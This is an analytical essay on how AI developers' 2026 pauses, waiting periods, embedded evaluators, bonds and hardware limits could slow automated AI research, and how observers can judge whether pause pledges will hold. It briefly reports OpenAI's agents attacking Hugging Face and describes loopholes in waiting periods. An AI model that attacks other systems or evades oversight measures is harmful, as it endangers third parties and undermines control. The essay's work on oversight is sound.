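On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and the security of its weights. He also said no incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In this respect the delay was more precautionary than OpenAI's pauses, which followed something going wrong.

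Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay applied only to pretraining, and the rest of Anthropic's research and development continued, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Researchers could keep improving their methods, so the run that starts in January may be better than the one they would have started in November.

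Anthropic did not give a dollar figure for the delay. At its early 2026 spending rate, six weeks of all its research computing would cost about $2.2 billion. The true waste must be much lower, because other research could use some of the computers set aside for the run. The company could lose more by releasing its next model late, especially if a rival releases a better one first.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the delay is real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and might have planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. A third pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its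 own safety problems that autumn, and that Chinese developers had fallen further behind. Both facts would lower R, the ground Anthropic could expect to lose by waiting. Evaluators with employee-like access could settle the first reader's doubt by finding out when the run was originally due to start.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances leave it no choice. Without the original schedule, it is difficult to tell which of these describes the delay.

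### The waiting period

Anthropic's other new measure directly limits automated AI research. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities, the company will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this a "first small step" and an experiment. Staff may still use the new model for safety research and the previous model for anything. Anthropic named no penalty for ending the experiment early.

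The law he proposes would set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Anthropic's own rule applies to every model that advances the frontier, whereas the proposed law would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could therefore avoid the legal wait by upgrading its models in steps too small to count as significant, unless the law compared each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

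The voluntary rule may also have a gap. Its 14-day wait begins after training, and the rule as Häggström quotes it does not mention unfinished versions of a model. If staff could use a nearly finished version to improve the next model, the company would get much of the benefit before the wait began. An evaluator would need to know which versions the company's researchers used each day, as well as when each model finished training.

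### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far superintelligent AI should surpass human capabilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

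Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one-in-eight, its perplexity falls to 8. Pachocki had put forward the idea a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*) and had published OpenAI's scores.

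Perplexity is a single number that changes gradually, so companies could tell when they were approaching a limit. But they would have to test every model on the same text and keep that text out of the training data. Perplexity could also fail to reflect some of the danger, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI had stopped this kind of training in both its pauses, and a limit based on perplexity alone might have allowed those runs to continue.

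Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to commit to this. Constantin notes that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They suggested only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal therefore gave OpenAI no definite new obligation that applied immediately. OpenAI's existing promise to halt at the Critical level is much more specific.

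### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much these measures would delay advanced AI. In its model, AI research is fully automated when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A later milestone is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives the following median delays.

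| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day figures assume that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

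The delays are modest because research continues with the previous model. If that model speeds up research four times and the new one would speed it up five times, a 14-day wait forgoes 14 days of progress at normal speed. The company can make that up in less than three days with the new model. The losses accumulate, though, because each new model is delayed and each delay also holds up the models that follow.

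Häggström's rougher calculation gives a delay of 84 days, assuming that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point of no return and that research would stop completely during each wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures model, in which research continues during the wait. It finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, so even the legally required wait he proposes would provide only part of that time.

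The delay to pretraining looks smaller still. Lifland estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. His figure is compatible with Amodei's description of the delay as very substantial, because the two men are measuring different things. A company that releases a model six weeks late could lose many customers, even if its researchers keep working and dangerous AI arrives only a few days later. Anthropic delayed the run mainly to improve its safeguards, and if it succeeds, the benefit could be much greater than a delay of two or three days suggests.

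#### How far to trust the estimates

All these estimates are medians of wide ranges, and they depend on when the group expects automation to arrive anyway. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that full automation of AI research will probably come in 2027 unless developers slow down substantially. Before METR assessed Anthropic, even the member of the group who expected full automation soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times.

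Another forecast, *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), adapts the AI Futures model to account for research skills that are hard to train because success is hard to measure, such as judging whether a better test score reflects something of real value. In the adapted model, if AI acquires this judgement as fast as other research skills, it can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027. If it learns six times more slowly, the date moves to February 2029. This one assumption shifts the date by 20 months, far more than any of the delays from waiting periods, so the calendar dates are much less reliable than the finding that a short wait causes a short delay.

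Lifland still thinks the 14-day experiment is worthwhile, partly because it lets a company practise. Staff have to decide when training has finished, which uses of a model count as capabilities research and how to prevent those uses. A company that has managed this for two weeks would find it easier to extend the wait to three months. He would prefer a longer wait, and also favours a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research.

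### Accidents and automated research

These events don't fit easily with the simplest version of the time-inconsistency argument, in which the incentive to continue always grows faster than the fear of continuing. OpenAI stopped twice during a very close race. It had promised to halt at a Critical rating, but it began restricting its research after the Hugging Face attack, before it concluded that Astra might deserve that rating. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment in February, yet it announced a delay 11 days after its shares began trading. In the stopping condition, H seems to have risen enough for both companies to accept some losses that no pledge required.

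The companies probably had motives besides fear of the technology. Condon reports that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing them to slow down, and members of Congress had introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July. A company might pause to protect its reputation or to head off such a law. President Trump opposed a slowdown, telling reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

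The companies also gave up fairly little. Far less fear is enough to outweigh a developer's losses from an 11-day pause than from a six-month one, because G, R and I are all much smaller. Anthropic's six-week delay was longer, but it affected only one run. None of these measures resembled the open-ended stop in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

No developer slowed down because a model had reached a threshold for automated AI research. Astra's rating concerned hacking. Anthropic declared on 10 November that its own research threshold had been met, but it attributed the later delay to a higher standard of safety and security. The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, but it begins whenever Anthropic trains a better model, whether or not that model has reached the threshold.

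An accident is much easier to notice than faster research. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI then had an incident to explain and a fault to fix. If a company's research doubles in speed, there may be no victim and no day when anything goes wrong, and the company may see the change mainly as success. An accident raises H without making the next model more valuable, whereas faster research raises both G and H.

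Developers can still fear faster research even when they have no accident to point to. In September, Amodei gave AI speeding up AI development as his first reason for slowing down, ahead of the Hugging Face attack. So far, the only limit Anthropic has placed on that acceleration by itself is the 14-day wait.

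## What behaviour would show that a pledge will hold

The slowdowns of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and no developer has yet had to decide whether to stop once its AI can do all of its research. Outsiders therefore have to judge what a company will do at that point from what it does now. While that point is far off, a developer that will stop (a "keeper") and one that will continue (a "breaker") have every reason to behave alike.

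### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can hold them to it. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. For example, two friends who have lost each other at a station have no reason to lie about where they are standing. But a developer that would break its pledge wants regulators and recruits to believe it would keep it, so it will make the same promises as a developer that would.

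A costly signal is an action that reveals intentions because someone without those intentions would lose too much by taking it. How much it reveals depends on how much more likely developers who will keep their pledge (keepers) are to take it than those who will not (breakers). Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is a keeper. Among 1,000 such developers, the observer would expect 300 keepers and 700 breakers.

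- Perhaps 95% of keepers and 90% of breakers would publish their safety tests on time. That makes 285 keepers and 630 breakers, so a developer that publishes on time has a 31% chance of being a keeper.
- Perhaps 60% of keepers and 10% of breakers would stop for three months while a close rival continued. That makes 180 keepers and 70 breakers, so a developer that stops has a 72% chance of being a keeper.

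The general rule is

odds after = odds before × k / b

where k is the share of keepers who would take the action and b is the share of breakers. The ratio k/b is about 1.06 for publishing on time and 6 for the three-month stop. A developer would have to publish on time about 33 times to be as reassuring as one that stopped once. Even that assumes that every report is fresh evidence, and it isn't, because a breaker that publishes one report on time will probably publish the next one on time too.

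Failing to do something easy is more revealing than doing it. Only 5% of keepers and 10% of breakers would publish a report late, so a late report lowers the chance that the developer is a keeper from 30% to 18%. If a developer has a clear occasion for the three-month stop and lets it pass, the chance drops to 16%.

So far, developers have complied with their frameworks mostly by running tests, writing reports and appointing committees while the threshold was still some way off. A developer that will later break its pledge could do the same. It may even build up such a record deliberately, like the chain store in game theory that fights early competitors to deter later ones.

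### Sinking costs

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to show that it is serious. It can sink costs by taking a loss now that it can't recover, whatever happens later. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to take a loss later only if it goes back on its word. A used-car dealer sinks a cost by renting an expensive showroom, and ties his hands by offering a year's free repairs, which he will have to pay for only if the cars are bad.

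In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the distinction to a government that wants to convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to destroy them. They find that sunk costs are a poor signal, because an aggressive government gains more from being trusted than a peaceful one does, and so will make the same sacrifice to look peaceful.

Pause pledges have the same problem. In the earlier example, a developer whose pledge people believed came out 10 ahead if it later stopped and 25 ahead if it continued. If a company could win the public's trust by giving 15 to safety research, the donation would be worthwhile only for a company that planned to break its pledge.

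A sunk cost can distinguish a company that will keep its pledge from one that will break it only if the same action costs the breaker more. A pause sometimes does, because the keeper thinks it prevents more harm. Suppose a pause loses either company 30, but the keeper thinks it prevents 22 of harm and the breaker thinks it prevents 2. The pause then costs the keeper a net 8, less than the 10 it gains from being believed. It costs the breaker a net 28, more than the 25 it would gain. Three kinds of restraint might work this way.

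One sign that a company will keep its pledge would be that it stops at a lesser threshold while rivals continue. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires a halt for Critical skills in hacking and biology as well as in automated AI research. A stop would be most informative if a written rule triggered it, since almost any company will stop to repair the damage after an accident. It should also last longer than the company's lead, so that the company falls behind.

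One sign that a pledge will hold is that the company accepts longer waits as research speeds up. Even a wait of fixed length forgoes more progress as the speed-up grows. A 14-day wait forgoes seven days of normal progress if the new model would raise the speed-up from two to two and a half times, but 14 days if it would raise it from four to five. A company could go further by promising in advance to lengthen the wait in proportion to the speed-up, for example from 14 days at a speed-up of two to 35 days at a speed-up of five.

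But nobody can measure the speed-up well. METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to three times, would mean a wait of nine to 21 days. A cruder rule, such as an extra week for each new model, would be easier to check.

A developer could rehearse a pause, just as companies hold fire drills to find problems such as a locked door before a real fire. An outside evaluator would choose the day. Executives would give the order, engineers would save and halt every large training run, and staff would lose access to the newest model for research. The evaluator would then record how long this took and what kept running. At Anthropic's spending rate in early 2026, a full day without any research computing would waste at most about $53 million.

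A pause drill tests whether a company is able to stop, rather than whether it wants to. If 90% of companies that would keep the pledge and 60% of those that would break it would hold a drill, a successful one raises the chance that the pledge will hold from 30% to 39%. The company also can no longer use the excuse, when it reaches the threshold, that stopping suddenly would be impractical.

A company can abandon any of these three kinds of restraint the same day, without anyone's permission. Outsiders may not notice for a while, as happened when OpenAI restarted its training in October. The company cannot recover the time it has already lost, so an honest signal remains evidence, but it does not bind the company to the next pause.

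### Tying hands

A keeper loses little by tying its hands, because it never expects to incur the penalty. It gives up some flexibility and risks having to stop for a false alarm. A breaker expects to incur the full penalty, so tying hands separates keepers from breakers better than sinking costs does. A large enough penalty also turns some breakers into keepers by raising P in the stopping condition.

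A public promise constrains a company slightly, since people may punish it for breaking its word. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country benefited. Customers may be just as forgiving if a broken pledge gets them a better model.

They also describe two reasons why a commitment that looks strong today may be weak later. The first, the power shift problem, is that a penalty that would hurt a government or company now may seem trivial once it has powerful AI. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge may change, or the same people may come to want different things when great power is within reach. To be binding, an arrangement has to hold up against both problems.

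| Arrangement | Who can undo it | How fast | Would outsiders know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the company | The company | Days | Yes, if the evaluators are free to speak |
| A veto held by an independent trust | A large majority of shareholders, or staff and investors in revolt | Days to months | Yes |
| A bond that the company forfeits by continuing | The company and whoever would collect, by agreement | Weeks, unless the bond is irrevocable | Only if the contract is public |
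| A waiting period in law | Lawmakers, courts or a lax regulator | Months to repeal, but days to grant an exemption | Yes for repeal, perhaps not for lax enforcement |
| Hardware that enforces a rule | Whoever can approve changes to its software | By the next update, unless the term is fixed | Probably, if the design is open |

#### Outside evaluators

An evaluator makes a breach harder to hide, though it cannot stop a training run. In the earlier example, a developer kept its word only if it thought the public had at least a 44% chance of noticing a breach. If evaluators raised that chance from 30% to 80%, the developer would pause.

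In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories. These terms are better than those for an earlier review of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that review altogether, though it removed nothing, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

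Through this arrangement, the public has already learned something it would not otherwise have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up of its research below a doubling, but the private version, which METR read, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version sounded more certain than the company was, though it was not false. Brinsa also notes that the arrangement was limited, since Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

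In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. The main objection is that METR is not independent, since some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. METR refuses money from the companies but accepts valuable free use of their models, and some of its funding traces back to investors in Anthropic. It also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges gives the least weight to the objection that Anthropic can dismiss the evaluators if it dislikes what they write, which a bank cannot do to its government supervisor.

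The risk of dismissal deserves more weight than that. METR has shown some independence, for example by criticising Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions (METR, 2026). But METR has never had to announce that Anthropic must stop, and nobody knows what would happen if it did. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard account of accountability, in which someone can see what an organisation does, demand an explanation and impose consequences. Embedded evaluators can do the first and, to some extent, the second, but not the third. The US medical device regulator can do all three, since it can order a recall or withdraw a product's approval. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary commitments by the leading developers as the weakest in design, though the ratings are one person's judgement.

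Evaluators also need something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of verification is premature because companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. A waiting period is easier to check than most safety claims because it mainly concerns who used which model for what on which day. It would be far harder to verify a company's judgement that its AI could not yet replace its researchers.

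A company could make dismissing its evaluators slower and more visible by giving them a contract with six months' notice and the right to publish their reasons for leaving. Public funding would ease some of the doubts about evaluators' financial independence. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) already says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

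#### A trust with a veto

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees could indirectly bring about a pause, since directors can overrule or replace a chief executive. They would have more direct control if the company needed their consent before using a model past the threshold in its research. The published policy requires their approval for some of Anthropic's risk reports but gives them no veto over training.

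Because the trustees own no shares, they have less financial reason to continue. This partly addresses the type shift problem, which is that the executives who made the promise may change their minds or leave. But the trustees can change too, and they depend on the company for information. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A veto would be more reliable if any such change took effect only after a year.

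Employees may also be able to overturn a decision that a board or trust has the formal authority to make. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days with most of the board replaced. A trust that stopped its company just before a huge payoff to employees could face a similar revolt, although the OpenAI dispute was not about a pause pledge and staff who feared a dangerous model might side with the trustees.

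#### Contracts and bonds

A company could deposit money with an independent trustee and get it back only if it stopped at the threshold. Patell and Guest call this a reducible cost, because the company recovers the money by keeping its word. They consider it one of the more promising kinds of signal, since it does not depend on public anger. In the example where a developer would lose 20 by stopping and 5 in trust by continuing, a deposit of 15 makes it indifferent, and a larger deposit makes it stop.

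The power shift problem makes it hard to choose the size of a real bond. A deposit of $10 billion sounds enormous, but a company worth $1 trillion would give it up if continuing raised its value by 2%. The company could deposit shares instead, so that the penalty grew along with its success. If continuing would raise the company's value by a fraction g, it has to deposit at least

g / (1 + g)

of its shares to remove the incentive, ignoring every other penalty and harm. For a 5% gain, that is just under 5% of the shares. For a tenfold rise in value, g is 9 and the deposit is 90%. A bond can therefore protect a pledge against an ordinary commercial temptation but probably not against the prospect of winning everything.

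Who would collect the penalty also matters. A cloud provider that sells the company its computing would make more money if the company continued, so it might agree to waive the penalty. A charity with a legal duty to collect would be a safer choice. American courts often refuse to enforce contractual penalties that are out of proportion to the harm they compensate, so the bond would need careful drafting. Listed companies must disclose their most important contracts, which makes it harder to cancel a large bond quietly.

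#### A waiting period in law

A law takes the decision away from the company and applies to its rivals too, so it lowers R as well as raising P. Besides the wait of 60 to 90 days, Amodei proposes letting the government block dangerous training. Lifland accepts that decisions to block a model will involve contested judgement, but still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

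Legislation could also strengthen the other arrangements. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends requiring the leading developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. A company under such a law could no longer dismiss every evaluator. Mowshowitz reports, with approval, that Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. If states had their own waiting periods, a later Congress could not end them merely by repealing the federal one.

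Lawmakers usually need months to repeal a law, but a regulator can weaken it much faster by granting exemptions or failing to inspect. The president has already opposed a slowdown, and a government that thought the newest model would give it a military advantage might be the first to want an exemption. Outsiders would have more trouble noticing exemptions than a repeal, unless the law required the regulator to publish them all.

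A company that calls for a law is not yet bound by it. Its support becomes more convincing if it backs a specific bill that carries real penalties, does not lobby for exceptions, and follows the bill's rules before they take effect. Anthropic has only partly done the last of these, since its own wait is 14 days.

#### Hardware that enforces a rule

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. The second processor could block training jobs above a certain size, or allow them only with a valid licence. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing fuses. The second processor could also stop the chip from working unless the owner installed a software update about every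 three months.

In this design, anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments could control the rules. A company cannot bind itself with a rule it can change, so to commit for a year it would need chips that rejected any looser rule until the year was over. But someone must be able to fix security flaws during that year, and whoever can change the software might also loosen the rule. Requiring several independent parties to approve each update would reduce this risk.

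Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the technology is feasible, but several technical problems remain, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it might take several years. That may be too late. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

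A limit on the size of training runs would also weaken over time. If software efficiency doubles every four and a half months, the same amount of computing will do about six times as much work after a year. It is much easier to build a chip that counts operations than one that distinguishes safety research from capabilities research, so hardware is better suited to enforcing a cap on computing power than to enforcing a waiting period.

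### How far the slowdowns of 2026 should move an observer

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer would pause for several months once its AI could do all of the company's research, even if rivals continued. Anthropic no longer promises to do this, so for Anthropic the 30% is the chance that it would pause anyway. The shares of keepers and breakers in the table are guesses, and each row starts again from 30%.

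| Conduct | Keepers who would do it | Breakers who would do it | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' calls for slower development | 95% | 85% | 32% |
| OpenAI's summer pause | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| OpenAI's September pause | 90% | 65% | 37% |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 70% | 45% | 40% |
| Anthropic's delay of a training run | 60% | 35% | 42% |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | 70% | 35% | 46% |

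The calls for slower development required the least sacrifice from AI companies. Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, and by Monday Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the heads of other large AI companies had also called for a slowdown. A board is unlikely to have approved a major sacrifice over a weekend.

After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI would probably have stopped to secure its systems even if it intended to break a pledge to pause later, since it would need secure systems either way. The September pause was a better signal because it also covered internal use of the most advanced models, but it lasted only 11 days and came while politicians were watching.

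Anthropic's delay is more informative than OpenAI's pauses because it didn't follow an accident, though it would be more informative still if outsiders knew the original schedule. Häggström compares the 14-day delay to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, meaning that it does too little good. Such a short delay is also a weak signal that a pledge will hold, because most developers that would break their pledge could wait that long too.

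Letting in evaluators has the highest figure because a company that plans to break its pledge does not want witnesses. Someone who agrees with Gyges would think many more such companies would let METR in. If 65% of them would, letting METR in raises the chance that the pledge will hold only to 32%.

The same executives chose Anthropic's three measures within 11 weeks as parts of one campaign, so multiplying the three ratios, which would give a 70% chance, counts much of the same evidence three times. If 60% of keepers and 25% of breakers would have adopted the whole package, the chance is 51%. But Anthropic also withdrew its pause pledge in February. If 30% of keepers and 60% of breakers would have done that, the chance falls back to 34%. For OpenAI, the two pauses together bring the chance to at most 41%. The difference between the two companies is smaller than the likely error in the guesses.

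### From small pauses to large ones

A sceptic can object that all this effort is wasted, because every observation so far comes from a time when companies had fairly little to lose by stopping. At the threshold, they will have more to lose than ever. Someone who returns a lost wallet with $20 in it might keep one with $2 million. A breaker that understands this will show restraint until it reaches the threshold. The power shift and type shift problems make the objection stronger, because the company may by then have different incentives and different people in charge.

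People do not always behave worse as the stakes rise. In 2019 Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal and colleagues reported an experiment in which they handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other places in 40 countries. Staff were more likely to contact the owner if the wallet contained money. In the three countries where some wallets held about $94, staff contacted the owners of those wallets most often. They may have felt that keeping a larger sum would make them more like thieves. A company may likewise feel more responsible when the danger is greater. But $94 is far less than the trillion dollars an AI developer might gain by breaking a pledge, so the experiment shows only that we can't assume honesty falls steadily as temptation grows.

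Restraint can be informative if a company repeats it while giving up more each time. Engineers learn more about a rope by loading it with 50, 100 and then 200 kilograms than by hanging 50 kilograms from it three times. Suppose an observer thinks the longest pause a developer would accept at automated AI research is between one day and 1,024 days, and is equally likely to fall in each of the ten doublings in that range. Two of those doublings lie above 256 days, so the observer would put the chance that the developer would accept a 256-day pause at 20%.

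| Longest stop the developer has accepted | Chance that it would accept 256 days |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 11 days | 31% |
| 64 days | 50% |
| 128 days | 67% |

These figures assume that a developer loses as much from a day's stop now as it will at the threshold. If it will lose four times as much then, an 11-day stop now is equivalent to one of less than three days at the threshold, and the chance rises only to 23%. The sceptic is right to discount early restraint, but it is still some evidence that the pledge will hold.

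The calculation also assumes that the developer isn't pausing just to appear trustworthy. A developer that would later break its pledge could accept a 64-day stop to avoid a law that would bind it later, if it expected to gain enough from breaking the pledge. This pretence becomes harder to keep up as the losses from pausing rise, but Patell and Guest's argument applies here too, because the gain from breaking the pledge may also be rising. Repeated restraint is most convincing when the company gains little from public trust, for instance when a strict law is already certain to pass.

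Binding arrangements avoid much of the problem because they change the choice a developer faces when the pause comes due. An observer who trusts the arrangement does not need to know whether the executives would keep their word. The arrangement might still fail under the highest pressure, but that is easier to investigate than a director's character, because lawyers can read the contract and engineers can try to defeat any chip used to enforce the pause.

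It remains unclear whether any penalty a company would accept today could outweigh a tenfold gain, and who would enforce the arrangement if the government also wanted the developer to continue. Observers also cannot wait for a track record at the threshold, since the first company to reach it may be the only case they see.

### Behaviour that would count against a pledge

Bad signs can change an observer's estimate more than good ones, because developers that will keep their pledge rarely have a reason to produce them. If 5% of the developers that will keep their pledge and 30% of those that will break it would dismiss their evaluators, a dismissal lowers the chance that the pledge will hold from 30% to 7%.

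- A company refuses even a modest binding arrangement, such as a pause drill, while the threshold is still far away.
- It loosens a threshold or removes a duty shortly before it would have to act, as Anthropic did with its lower research threshold in February.
- Its public statements are more confident than its private estimates.
- It refuses more of its evaluators' requests, widens the categories of information that they must remove, or lets fewer of its own staff see the full evidence.
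- It shortens its waits as research speeds up, or uses unfinished versions of a model to avoid them.
- It signs large new computing contracts without any right to defer payment during a safety pause, or ties executives' pay to release dates.
- It endorses a law in general terms and lobbies against the clauses that would bind it.

Any of these can have an innocent explanation, since evaluators may be incompetent and a threshold may be badly written. A company that expects to need such changes can reduce suspicion by promising to apply stricter rules at once but looser ones only six months after publishing them. A company that would keep its pledge anyway would lose little from the delay, while one that would break it could no longer rewrite it in the weeks before crossing the threshold. It could still rewrite the pledge early if it saw the threshold coming more than six months ahead.
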